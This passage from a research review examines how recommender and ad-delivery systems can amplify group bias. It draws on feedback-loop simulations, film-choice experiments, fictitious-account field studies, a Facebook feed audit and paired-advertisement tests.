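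Much of that gap comes from the network, because minority authors had fewer followers. The model's settings imply that even random ranking would have shown their posts only about 75% as often as majority authors' posts. Ranking by past interactions had a larger effect on who saw the posts. Majority users made up 45% of minority authors' followers but received 15% of the recommendations of those authors' professional posts. Random ranking would have given them about 30%.

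In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation, the disadvantage grew over time only when the ranking score gave enough weight to past interactions, not when posts were ranked at random or by topic. The researchers chose a large weight partly to make the effect appear within 10,000 steps, so the simulation doesn't show how fast such a loop runs on a real platform.

### Creators and viewers who leave or adapt

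Creators who get little exposure may post less or give up. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with two large groups of users and one small one. One creator appeals to the large groups, which account for 200 of every 210 views, and another makes niche content for the small group. If the platform shows all users what they like best, the niche creator gets 10/210 of the exposure, or 4.8%. Creators in the example leave if they get less than 10%, so the niche creator leaves and the small group loses the content it valued most. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share prevents this, but it also forces the platform to promote a third creator whose work nobody likes.

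Viewers can also leave when a system serves them badly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates this, with newcomers replacing the people who leave. In the simulation, one group shrank from 504 users to 89, or 8.9% of the platform. If viewers favor authors from their own group, the shrinking group's authors would lose the audience most likely to respond to them.

Creators who stay may change what they post. In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation, minority authors with more interest in the majority's topics had their professional posts recommended to majority users slightly more often (a correlation of 0.14), while those with more interest in the minority's own topics had theirs recommended less often (−0.23). The simulated authors never changed their behavior, so this is evidence only of an incentive to conform. If real authors did conform, an audit might find a smaller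 gap in reach and miss that they had given up topics they cared about.

### Loops that stall or run in reverse

The count rule predicts a steady decline for the weaker group, but some simulations found little change. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, studied the listening histories of 112,291 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.3% of the artists in those histories and 25.4% of the artists a collaborative filter recommended, so the filter reproduced the imbalance almost exactly. But on average, the first woman appeared in about eighth place in a user's recommendations, while the first man appeared in first or second. Part of this difference may come from women being clustered in some users' lists, since a 25% average can combine lists full of women with lists that contain none.

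The researchers then simulated 20 rounds in which users played everything in their top ten. When they moved each male artist down seven places, women's share of recommendations rose to almost two percentage points above women's share of users' original listening. A standard measure of accuracy fell by 4.9%. The feedback loop then reinforced the correction. The model, retrained on what users had played, started to recommend more women itself, so the correction had to move fewer artists in later rounds.

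A simulation that assumes users play whatever is recommended makes any correction look effective. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, therefore compared four models of user choice, including one in which listeners were 10% more likely to play tracks by men. Over five rounds of retraining, the re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than listeners' behavior did, and exposure changed little from round to round. They also cite a field study at Spotify, where recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing increase in women's share of the tracks that users chose for themselves.

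The biased listeners may have had little effect because the starting data covered eight years of listening, which a few simulated rounds could hardly shift. Mansoury and colleagues give a formula for this kind of dilution. Suppose the log contains D interactions, a new round adds K more, and the new ones involve items that are more popular by an amount θ. The average popularity in the log then rises by:

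increase = K × θ / (D + K)

If a round adds 1% to the log, the average moves by about 1% of θ. Feedback loops should therefore run faster on platforms that train mainly on recent data.

A single measurement can't show which direction a feedback loop is pushing outcomes. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shopping and music listening with data from Amazon and Last.fm. Users accepted a recommendation with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the system retrained periodically. At the end of the simulations, individual users' choices could appear more varied when reliance on recommendations was higher. But at any fixed level of reliance, variety fell over time under every recommender tested. An audit that compares two groups' reach on a single date could mislead in the same way.

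All these simulations are simplified. Most use a few thousand users or fewer, and several keep tastes or networks fixed. Scale alone can change the results. Morini and colleagues found that limiting part of the feed to followed accounts weakened the popularity loop when there were 1,000 accounts, but not in larger simulations. Researchers can use these models to identify rules that enlarge a gap, but they need data from a particular platform to estimate the gap's size there.

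### Exploration and correction for exposure

Exploration means reserving some slots for posts that the model would not otherwise choose. In the two-group example, suppose the platform splits 10% of impressions equally between the groups and divides the rest by the count rule. Group B's share then levels off at about 30% instead of falling toward zero. With 20% reserved, it levels off at 40%. Under winner-takes-all, reserving 10% would leave B with only 5% of impressions, but those impressions would give the model data to learn from if viewers began to respond better to B's posts.

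*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical study of how users' interests drift to extremes, found that continuous random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items protected best against this drift. A perfectly accurate model often sped it up. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, showed that random noise in users' interests does not prevent a loop, although occasionally resetting those interests limits it.

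Even with random exploration, a creator's reach can depend a lot on luck. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a platform whose users agreed on which creators were best and followed a new creator only if that creator was better than everyone they already followed. An outcome counted as fair to a creator if they ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. Across 20,000 runs, the creator with the worst odds got a fair outcome 57% of the time when recommendations followed popularity and 58% when they were random.

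Order matters in this model because users don't follow a creator if they have already seen a better one. Jaoua and colleagues therefore divided users into equal groups and showed each group a different ordered pair of creators in the first two rounds. Every creator then got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. The benefit shrank when the platform already had a biased history, which suggests that exploration works best early.

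*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes large-scale early exploration on the video platform Kwai, where a system sends each new item to 200 users, then measures whether the ordinary recommender goes on to give it a much larger audience. The system's developers also want more creators to stay active, but they note that this effect builds too slowly to see easily in a single experiment. Long tests are also rare in research. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias over several rounds or on a live system. Just six of those reported both fairness and performance.

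A platform can also correct its data for exposure by dividing clicks by impressions, which turns the count rule into the rate rule. To correct for position as well, it can give more weight to clicks on lower-placed posts. In the earlier example, dividing the 2.9% click rate in second place by 0.57 recovers the true 5%. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could make users' choices less alike and increase the value users got from them.

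Weighting can't recover responses to posts the system never showed, so it still needs some exploration. It also doesn't remove the original difference in clicks, whether or not viewers value group B's posts less.

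## Experiments on how users respond to content from different groups

One group's posts may get fewer clicks because their content differs. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by randomly varying the name or face attached to the same content.

### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues built a mock feed to test whether choosing quickly makes people favor their own group. Participants saw films three at a time from a list of 42, each with a real review and a line such as "Amanda A. recommends". They could open the full review or load more films. They had to choose four films, and afterward received a link to watch one of them. The researchers randomly assigned the recommenders' names, which signaled both race and gender. On average, 64% of the names suggested a white person, 22% a Hispanic person and 14% a Black person.

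About half of the participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were assured that this was plenty, and saw a slower clock.

The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to match the racial makeup of the United States. According to the paper's text, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. In the paper's regression table, these figures are 3.0 and 0.9, and the 0.9 is not statistically significant. By the table's figures, haste widened the gap by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about four points. Rushed participants chose 16.4% of the out-group films they saw, compared with 18.2% for unhurried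 participants, while both chose about 19% of own-group films.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't replicate this result. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points when participants weren't rushed and 0.5 points when they were. Neither figure is statistically significant, although the data can't rule out a gap of more than two points in either condition. The precision-weighted average effect of rushing across the two experiments is about 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.8, which is weak evidence for the theory's central assumption.

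The time pressure may have been too mild. In the first experiment, unhurried participants took only 5.7 of their 15 minutes on average, and rushed participants took 3.8 of their five. Agan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they didn't know how fast people had to go before they chose automatically. They registered two larger experiments, each with 1,600 white men, and set the rushed limit at five minutes in one and one minute in the other. They designed each to detect an effect of at least 2.1 points, so either could miss an effect half that size. The registry entry listed no results when last updated in July 2025.

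The definition of "own group" also makes the results hard to interpret. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. For a white man, the own group therefore included Black men and white women, and only Black and Hispanic women were in the out-group. The second experiment compared those women, who recommended about 15% of the films participants saw, with everyone else, so it can't separate a racial penalty from a gender penalty.

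### What the ranking models learned

Agan and colleagues then used the choices from each condition to train a separate ranking model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each model was trained on 70% of the participants in its condition and then ranked films for the remaining 30% from both conditions, so the models trained on rushed and unhurried choices were tested on the same people. The table uses the paper's regression results.

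| Experiment | Condition | Own-group advantage in choices (percentage points) | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First | Rushed | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, the condition with the larger gap in choices also produced the larger gap in rankings. In the second, participants showed no significant bias, yet both models ranked own-group films significantly higher. The model trained on rushed choices did so by a larger margin, even though those choices had the smaller gap.

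Agan and colleagues interpret this mainly as detection, since averaging can reveal a bias too small to find in the choices. Sorting could also have magnified a true gap of under one point into a gap of two or three places, but that doesn't easily explain why the order of the two conditions reversed. Magnification could explain the reversal if rushed choices were harder to predict from genre and rating, because the recommender's group would then have more influence on the predictions. The paper doesn't show that rushed choices were harder to predict.

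Noise is at least as plausible an explanation. The rushed model in the second experiment learned from about 1,300 showings of out-group films, which led to about 160 choices. With so few choices, chance could easily produce a gap of a point in either direction, which the model would then learn. The small standard errors on the rankings don't rule this out, because they measure how consistently one trained model ranked films, not how much the ranking would change with new participants. One could test for noise directly by shuffling the recommenders' names many times, retraining the model each time and counting how often a gap of 3.3 places appeared.

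White men may still have a small real bias toward their own group. Three separate samples of white men, including one from the third experiment, chose from randomly ordered films, and their own-group advantages were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 points. Together, these results suggest a gap of about 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

### Letting the model set the order

The third experiment tested how people choose from a list sorted by a biased model. Agan and colleagues recruited 757 more white men and rushed all of them. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them as ranked by the second experiment's model trained on rushed choices.

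That model ranked own-group films 8.3 places higher on average, about the same boost it gave films in a participant's favorite genre. This is more than double the model's gap in the second experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With random order, the own-group advantage in choices was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. With the model's order, it was 4.3 points according to the regression table, or 3.6 according to the text. Out-group films fell from 18% to 11% of the films participants chose.

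The names were random, so the out-group films were no worse than the others. Most of the change probably came from position, since participants looked at only about 27 of the 42 films. But the two groups also had different instructions. Participants who saw the model's order were told it reflected "what we think you'd like most", which may have led them to trust the top of the list.

This result holds even if the model learned its original bias by chance, because the bias would still have changed what people chose. If a new model were trained on those choices without a correction for position, its training data would contain a gap of about four points, which would be too large to dismiss as chance.

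### Invented people on real platforms

Field experiments avoid artificial tasks. Researchers use fictitious accounts to approach real users who don't know about the study, then count the responses.

Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, used 80 Twitter accounts posing as economics PhD students. They had the accounts follow 6,920 people from #EconTwitter, Twitter's community of academic economists, and recorded who followed back. They signaled race and gender with AI-generated faces, changing only the skin tone or gender of each base image. Each account's description named either a top-ranked or a lower-ranked university.

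White students were 12% more likely than Black students to be followed back, and students at top-ranked universities were 21% more likely than those at lower-ranked ones. Attending a top-ranked university did not remove the racial gap. Black men at top-ranked universities were followed back 16.7% of the time, about the same as white men at lower-ranked universities (16.4%).

Women did better than men, at 20.8% against 16.6%, although most research on the economics profession has found discrimination against women. Ajzenman and colleagues suggest that some users wanted to offset the barriers women face, while others were looking for social rather than professional contact. Male users favored women by 5 percentage points, the reverse of an own-group preference. Female users favored women by 2.5 points, but the difference between male and female users could be due to chance. A ranking model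 trained on these responses would tend to promote women, whatever the users' motives.

About 15% of the users followed at least one account devoted to diversity in economics. These users followed back Black and white students equally often, but the sample was too small to establish that they treated race differently from other users. They also favored students from top-ranked universities much more strongly than other users did.

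Another Twitter experiment, *Racial Minorities Face Discrimination From Across the Political Spectrum*, approached 5,951 users, balanced between left and right, from accounts that varied in apparent race and politics. As its title indicates, users on both sides discriminated. Krishnan Nair and his co-authors used 18 accounts, according to PsyPost's *Racial bias in social media connections crosses political lines, study finds*. With so few, one unusually appealing or suspicious profile could affect the results.

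In the largest of these experiments, *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) created more than 400 LinkedIn profiles of young men with business degrees and sent connection requests to about 20,000 users. Each profile had a twin with an equivalent résumé and a face that software had altered to change the apparent race but not the expression, hairstyle or clothing. Each user received one request from a Black profile and one from a white profile, four weeks apart. Users accepted 23% of the Black profiles' requests and 26% of the white profiles', so the white profiles ended up with networks about 13% larger.

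The gap was larger among women (4.3 points) than men (1.9 points), and larger among younger users than older ones. A panel of 269 experts had predicted the opposite for both gender and age. Black users didn't favor Black profiles. Their acceptance rate was 1.3 points higher for white profiles, though the difference was not statistically significant. A simple preference for one's own group can't explain this pattern, and it seems more likely that many kinds of users penalize Black profiles.

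The researchers then swapped the faces on half of the profiles, so that Black and white profiles had equivalent networks, and asked their contacts for career advice. Black profiles got replies from 20.4% of contacts and white profiles from 21.1%. The margin of error allows a gap of about 3 points, as large as the one in acceptances, though Evsyukova and colleagues describe this null result as precise. The result covers only people who had already accepted at least one of the requests. With their original networks, white profiles would be expected to get about 24% more replies than Black profiles, mostly because they had more contacts to ask.

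Evsyukova and colleagues doubt that snap judgments were the main cause of the gap in acceptances. LinkedIn users in a separate survey said they took around three minutes to consider a request, and only 18% said they decided within seconds. People often misjudge how long they take, so this evidence is modest, but it suggests that slowing users down might not remove the bias.

Feeds usually learn from responses that take less effort than these, such as likes. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment on Meta's platforms, found that advertisements featuring people with darker skin got 10.39% fewer likes. An advertiser would have to spend 11.59% more per photo to get the same number, which is the same gap stated as a cost (1 ÷ 0.8961 ≈ 1.116). Meta appeared to show the advertisements to different kinds of users, but the researchers found no evidence that this widened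 the gap.

The racial gaps in follow-backs, connections and likes are all between about 10% and 13%. In the earlier example of posts tested on 100 people, a similar gap of 10% in click rates led to 36% fewer promotions.

### How far the results carry over to feeds

The models in the film experiments were very small, with ten inputs each and training data from about 250 to 360 participants. A platform has far more data, so its model is less likely to mistake chance for a pattern. It also has more information about each item, so the author's group is less likely to determine the order. But its model can reliably learn a gap of half a point, which would be too small to detect in a sample of a few hundred people.

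Those ten inputs included the race and gender of both participants and recommenders. Because the researchers had assigned names at random, nothing else about a film indicated its recommender's group. Without the race and gender labels, the models could not have penalized out-group recommenders, so the experiments don't test whether a model can reconstruct a group from proxy features.

The task also differed from scrolling a feed, because participants had to choose exactly four films, whereas someone using a feed can ignore everything. They knew only the recommenders' first names and an initial, and such names can suggest social class as well as race. The Twitter and LinkedIn researchers used race-neutral names for this reason. But their invented accounts were new and had little history, so users may have relied on the face more than they would with a friend or a familiar creator.

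In the follow-back and connection experiments, the researchers chose whom to approach, so the platforms' ranking models had little influence on the results. The researchers didn't ask users how much they would value the connection, so some of the gap could reflect a considered preference.

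## Audits of real users' Facebook feeds in the United States and India

The film experiments showed that a small model can learn an own-group advantage from people's choices, but a platform's model has far more data and may behave differently. Between March and October 2020, Agan and colleagues audited Facebook's News Feed, the site's main feed of posts, and People You May Know, its list of suggested friends. They defined a user's own group by race in the United States and by religion in India, where most participants were Hindu or Muslim.

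### Recording feeds over a shared screen

The researchers had no access to Facebook's model, so they studied its output in real accounts. In a video call of about an hour, each participant logged in to Facebook and shared their screen with an assistant, called an enumerator. Together they went through the first 60 posts that weren't advertisements. For each post by a person rather than a company, the participant rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The enumerator noted the post's position, its age, whether it came from a Facebook group, and the apparent race of its author. In India, enumerators judged authors' religion from their names. Participants didn't know which details the enumerators were recording.

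The ratings let the researchers compare posts that a participant wanted equally. Some people give higher ratings than others, so the researchers measured each participant's ratings against that person's own average and spread.

All 662 American participants supplied News Feed data. Of these, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions, and a different 104 showed the enumerator the posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The researchers recruited 200 people in India and analyzed News Feed data from 183 of them and friend suggestions from 172.

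Neither sample was representative of its country's population. The American participants were recruited through research labs and had an average age of 27. About 68% were women, and enumerators judged 41% to be Asian, 40% white and 9% Black. The Indian participants were recruited through colleges and had an average age of 23. About 61% were men, and 30% were Muslim, roughly twice the Muslim share of India's population.

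### The size of the gap

Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post in News Feed and how familiar they were with each person in People You May Know. The table shows how many places higher own-group items ranked than other-group items with the same rating.

| Ranking | Own-group advantage (places) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, United States | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.60 |
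| News Feed, India | 1.11 | 0.33 to 1.89 |
| People You May Know, United States | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.19 |
| People You May Know, India | 0.15 | −0.53 to 0.84 |

In both countries, News Feed favored posts from users' own group, but the researchers found no clear gap in friend suggestions. In the American feeds, an own-group post was 2.2 percentage points more likely than an equally wanted out-group post to appear in the first ten places. On average, posts by people had an 18.3% chance of appearing there. An earlier analysis of the audit, in Davenport's *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (2022), found that own-group posts were up to 25% more likely to reach the top five. In India, the difference for the first ten places was 0.7 points and not statistically significant, so it's unclear whether the preference for own-group posts affected the posts users were most likely to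 see.

An advantage of 1.19 places out of 60 is small. In a random pairing of an own-group post and an out-group post from the same American feed, the own-group post would come first about 52% of the time. That is far below the 76% in the earlier simulation of sorting, probably in part because Facebook's model had much more information. It used thousands of signals, according to *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021). A small gap could still matter if it recurs in many feeds and the platform trains on the resulting clicks.

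Agan and colleagues report that in the American feeds, own-group posts from the quarter that participants wanted least ranked slightly above out-group posts from the next quarter up. This was partly because stated preferences had little influence on rank. A post that a participant wanted one standard deviation more than another ranked only about 1.7 places higher.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as one would expect if all 28,747 American posts were independent, but each participant supplied about 43 of them, and some friends probably appeared more than once. The American gap would stay statistically significant unless its standard error were almost three times as large, while the Indian gap would lose significance if its standard error grew by just over 40%.

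The published estimates also pool every group. They show that own-group posts ranked higher on average, but not how posts by Black authors ranked in white users' feeds, or whether the gap was the same size for Hindu and Muslim users. They also omit each group's total reach, which depends partly on how many of its potential viewers belong to the same group.

### Close friends and strangers

Facebook was already promoting close friends' posts when the audit began. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explained that the company had asked users to list their closest friends, then looked for patterns that identified such friendships, such as appearing in the same photos, commenting on the same posts and checking in at the same places. Facebook used these patterns to rank close friends' posts higher. If people's closest friends tend to share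 their race or religion, this would move posts from a user's own group up the feed even if users clicked without prejudice.

Agan and colleagues tested whether family ties explain the gap by asking 120 American participants how they knew each author. Own-group posts by people outside the family still ranked 1.16 places higher, so family ties don't explain the gap, but close friendships still might. Participants in the same sessions also rated how well they knew each author from 1 to 7. The paper doesn't use those ratings to compare own-group and out-group authors whom participants knew equally well, which would be a more direct test.

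About 37% of the American posts by people were in Facebook groups, where members often don't know each other, so some authors may have been strangers to the user. If Facebook ranked group posts lower, and their authors were more often from the out-group, part of the average gap would be a difference between friends and strangers. The main estimates don't separate group posts from other posts.

Even if closeness explains the gap, the gap would not be harmless, because Facebook was giving closeness more weight than participants did. If participants wanted close friends' posts more, and those friends were mostly own-group, they should have rated own-group posts higher. But the ratings were nearly equal, with 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts in the top quarter. The cause could then be a product decision rather than prejudice in users' clicks. These two causes are hard to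 separate, because Facebook infers closeness partly from how often people interact, and people may interact less with out-group friends.

From 2019, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and it used their answers alongside engagement to rank the feed. The audit can show that the final ranking differed from participants' ratings, but not which part of the system caused the difference.

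### Whether participants' ratings can be trusted

A participant who preferred own-group posts might not have admitted it to an enumerator. Agan and colleagues asked 50 participants what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race or bias. They add that hiding a preference would have required participants to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. But a habit of being a little generous to out-group friends would also have hidden it, even if participants didn't know what the study was about.

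The researchers also argue that dishonest ratings should have produced a false gap in People You May Know. But those ratings were of how familiar participants were with someone, which people have little reason to misstate, so the comparison doesn't test whether participants were candid about which posts they wanted.

Random errors in the ratings are less of a concern. They would weaken the link between ratings and rank but wouldn't hide a large difference between the average ratings of own-group and out-group posts. To explain the gap, errors would have to consistently favor out-group posts.

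### Judging authors' race and religion

Enumerators judged each author's group from only a profile and a post. Their judgments of participants' race matched what participants reported 85% of the time, but nobody asked the posts' authors to report theirs. If enumerators misjudged 15% of authors at random, they would have labeled some own-group posts as out-group and vice versa, making a real gap look smaller. The true American gap would then be about 1.8 places rather than 1.2. Errors that weren't random could have biased the estimate in either direction. In India, enumerators recorded a religion for only 87% of the posts, probably because some names were hard to classify.

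### Posts that never appeared

An audit of displayed posts can miss the most serious kind of exclusion, which is leaving posts out of the feed entirely. Suppose a user's own-group and out-group friends each write 100 posts that the user would value equally. Facebook shows 40 of the own-group posts and 20 of the out-group posts, evenly mixed. The displayed posts from each group have the same average rank, so the audit finds no gap, even though the out-group posts were half as likely to be shown.

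According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a simple model now picks about 500 posts from everything a user's friends, groups and followed pages have shared, and the main ranking orders only those. The audit covered only the first 60 posts in each feed, so it may have understated the total gap. Participants also didn't rate the missing posts, and they might have wanted to see those from one group more than those from the other.

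### Why friend suggestions are an imperfect comparison

Agan and colleagues chose People You May Know because they expected people to think harder before adding a friend than before reacting to a post. They surveyed 300 people to check this, using nine measures such as mental effort and time spent. Respondents reported deliberating more about friend requests on all nine, by 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations. The audit results fit the theory's prediction that a model trained on more deliberate choices will be less biased.

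But the two products differ in many other ways. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (December 2024) describes software that gathers candidates from friends of friends and shared groups, then predicts how likely the user is to send a request and how likely the other person is to accept it. The inputs include mutual friends, unanswered requests and how often the suggested person has accepted requests before. An older Facebook help page, quoted by Gizmodo, gave mutual friends as the most common reason for a suggestion. A ranking that depends heavily on such network data might show little own-group advantage no matter how quickly people decide.

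Users' friend networks may also produce much of the sorting by group before the suggestions are ordered. About 59% of the American suggestions and 67% of the Indian ones were from the user's own group. If a user's friends of friends are mostly from one group, the list will be too, and analyzing the order within the list would not detect this.

Familiarity is also a poor measure of whom users want to add as friends, since a user may know a former colleague well and not want to add them. In the United States, the average positions of own-group and out-group suggestions were almost identical even before any adjustment (30.4 and 30.3), so the familiarity measure didn't hide a large gap in rank. But without knowing whom participants wanted as friends, it is impossible to tell whether equal ranks reflected their wishes.

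Data from deliberate decisions can also be biased. Users in the LinkedIn experiment accepted fewer requests from Black profiles, even though people say they take their time over such decisions. If Facebook users behave the same way, a model trained on friend requests could learn a racial gap.

The evidence that the gap differs between News Feed and friend suggestions is strong only in the unweighted American data, where the difference is about 1.4 places, with a standard error of 0.3. In India the difference is just under one place, with a standard error of about 0.5, and is not statistically significant.

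Weighting also weakens the American contrast between News Feed and friend suggestions. When Agan and colleagues weighted their data to match the US population by gender, race, age and education, the News Feed gap stayed at 1.19 places, although its standard error doubled. Their conclusion that the weighted results were similar is fair for News Feed, but the estimate for friend suggestions changed from −0.24 to 0.35, and its confidence interval extended to about 1.2 places. The weighted data therefore can't rule out an own-group advantage in friend suggestions as large as the one in News Feed.

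### The double penalty

If a feed shows out-group posts less prominently, and users are less likely to respond to the ones they see, the two effects multiply:

chance of a response = chance the user sees the post × chance the user responds after seeing it

In *Human Connections and Algorithmic Biases*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues call it a double penalty when users see out-group friends' posts less often and are also less likely to respond to those they see. If both rates are 10% lower, for example, out-group friends get 19% fewer responses.

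To look for this pattern on Facebook, the researchers compared the share of own-group posts in three sets. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten that participants had reacted to or commented on. The first increase would reflect the ranking model's penalty on out-group posts, and the second would reflect users' own tendency to engage less with those posts.

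These percentages probably have different denominators. The 50.5% makes sense only if the total includes company posts, which belong to neither group. People wrote roughly 80% of the posts in the first ten places but 72% of all posts, so part of the rise from 44.7% to 50.5% comes from Facebook ranking people above companies. Among posts by people, the paper's other figures imply that the own-group share was about 63% in the first ten places, compared with 60% across all 60.

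It's unclear whether the 59.9% includes company posts. If it covers only posts by people, own-group posts made up a slightly smaller share of the posts participants responded to than of the posts at the top of the feed, and there is no sign of a second penalty. If it includes company posts, the increase is real, but it might reflect a tendency to respond to friends rather than companies.

The samples also differed, with 654 participants for the first two figures and 102 for the third. Agan and colleagues repeated the comparison using only those 102, which removes the difference in samples but not the problem with the denominators. Some of the recent responses may also have been to posts that weren't in the feed the enumerator recorded. Participants could have found those posts through notifications or by visiting a friend's profile, so the feed's ranking may not have determined what they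 saw.

Davenport's earlier analysis measured how far each own-group share exceeded a base rate. The excess was 50% to 100% larger among recent responses than at the top of the feed, though the confidence intervals were fairly wide. Comparing with a base rate is better, but it works only if the base rate suits both measures. The film experiment in which a biased model set the order is stronger evidence that rankings can increase bias in choices, because the researchers controlled what participants saw.

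### Later audits and the age of the data

No replication of the Facebook audits appears to have been published, and the study is still a working paper. Later projects have collected feeds in better ways but asked different questions. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes Citizen Browser, a desktop application that periodically captured the feeds of more than 1,000 paid participants, who reported their own race, gender, age and politics. This method doesn't need an enumerator at each session and can follow the same feed for weeks.

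The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) reported that 2,601 people had contributed data by March 2021, and compared what women and men saw. The project also reported that official COVID-19 information was reaching fewer Black people on Facebook. Both comparisons are between groups of viewers, not groups of post authors, so they don't test whether a feed ranks out-group posts lower. Viewers in different groups also have different friends and follow different pages, and The Markup warned against treating its comparisons as evidence that Facebook had targeted anyone.

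Researchers can also audit feeds through data donation, in which users give them copies of their own platform data. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) used this method to study exposure to political content rather than group bias. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that Kaplan and Sapiezynski examined how viewers' demographics affect what TikTok shows them and found that age mattered most.

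Agan and colleagues suspected that the problem extends beyond Facebook. In December 2022 they surveyed 576 adults about their behavior on seven platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Amazon. People reported giving some actions much less thought than others. This is a reason to audit those platforms, but the survey didn't measure group bias on any of them.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* also found that earlier audits of that platform were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. Facebook's ranking has changed since the last audit session as well. In April 2021, six months after that session, Facebook announced that it would use survey answers more in ranking. According to Meta, by June 2026 the system predicted whether a user would scroll past a post, partly from how often the user had quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the previous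 week. Agan and colleagues expect this sort of fast, low-effort behavior to carry the most bias, but their 2020 figures don't measure how large the gap is now.

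## Paired-advertisement tests of ad delivery

The Facebook audits needed hundreds of volunteers to share their screens, and the researchers still could not control which posts the feed had to rank. Advertisers have that control, because anyone with an account and a payment card can write an advertisement, choose which users are eligible to see it, and read the platform's report on who saw it.

A lopsided audience is weak evidence by itself that ad delivery is biased. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) cites a ProPublica finding that Facebook showed a company's construction job ads to an audience that was 87% men, although the company hadn't targeted men. But more men than women may have been online at the time, or other advertisers may have outbid the company for women's attention. To control for this, auditors buy two ads with the same budget, eligible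 audience and running time. Outside influences should affect both ads alike, so auditors compare the two audiences. If both are 60% Black, there is no measured skew, but if one is 60% Black and the other 50%, the skew is 10 percentage points.

### How the auction picks a winner

Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it runs an auction among the ads for which that user is eligible. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

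total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user, so Meta's software determines all three quantities.

Suppose a job ad bids $1 per click and has a quality score worth half a cent. The system predicts that one man has a 2.5% chance of clicking and one woman has a 2.4% chance. The ad is worth 3.0 cents in his auction and 2.9 cents in hers. If the best competing ad is worth 2.95 cents in both, only the man sees the job ad.

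Over many auctions, the effect depends on how close the competition is. If the best competing ads are spread evenly between 2 and 4 cents, the job ad wins 50% of the auctions for men like him and 45% of those for women like her. If they are spread evenly between 2.8 and 3.1 cents, it wins 67% and 33%. The gap in predicted click rates is a tenth of a percentage point in both cases.

### Pictures that people could not see

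Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) introduced the paired method in *Discrimination through optimization* and spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They started with gender because Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches. They ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad at the same time. Both ads were open to the same American men and women, whom the researchers had selected with lists of random phone numbers. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men on average, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

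The researchers then reduced both ads to a website link and a blank image, and their audiences were 48% and 40% men. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored the large gap. In another test, they swapped the two pictures about six and a half hours into the run, and within an hour the gender proportions had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so viewers' reactions to the new pictures don't explain the reversal.

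To rule out the effect of viewers' reactions, Ali and colleagues chose five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on Facebook, but the image files still held the original data. With all American adults eligible, the ads with masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, while those with feminine pictures reached audiences that were about 45% men. These figures were practically the same whether or not people could see the pictures.

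Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone responded to the ads. The experiment doesn't show how the software learned to make those predictions. It most likely learned from past responses to similar ads, since platforms track how different users interact with ads and use those records to help decide who sees later ones.

### Voter files and regions

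Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it reports their region. Ali and colleagues combined these reports with North Carolina's public voter file, which gives each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded a list with only white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington and only Black voters from the areas around Charlotte, Greensboro and other cities. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, the researchers could infer that the viewer was white.

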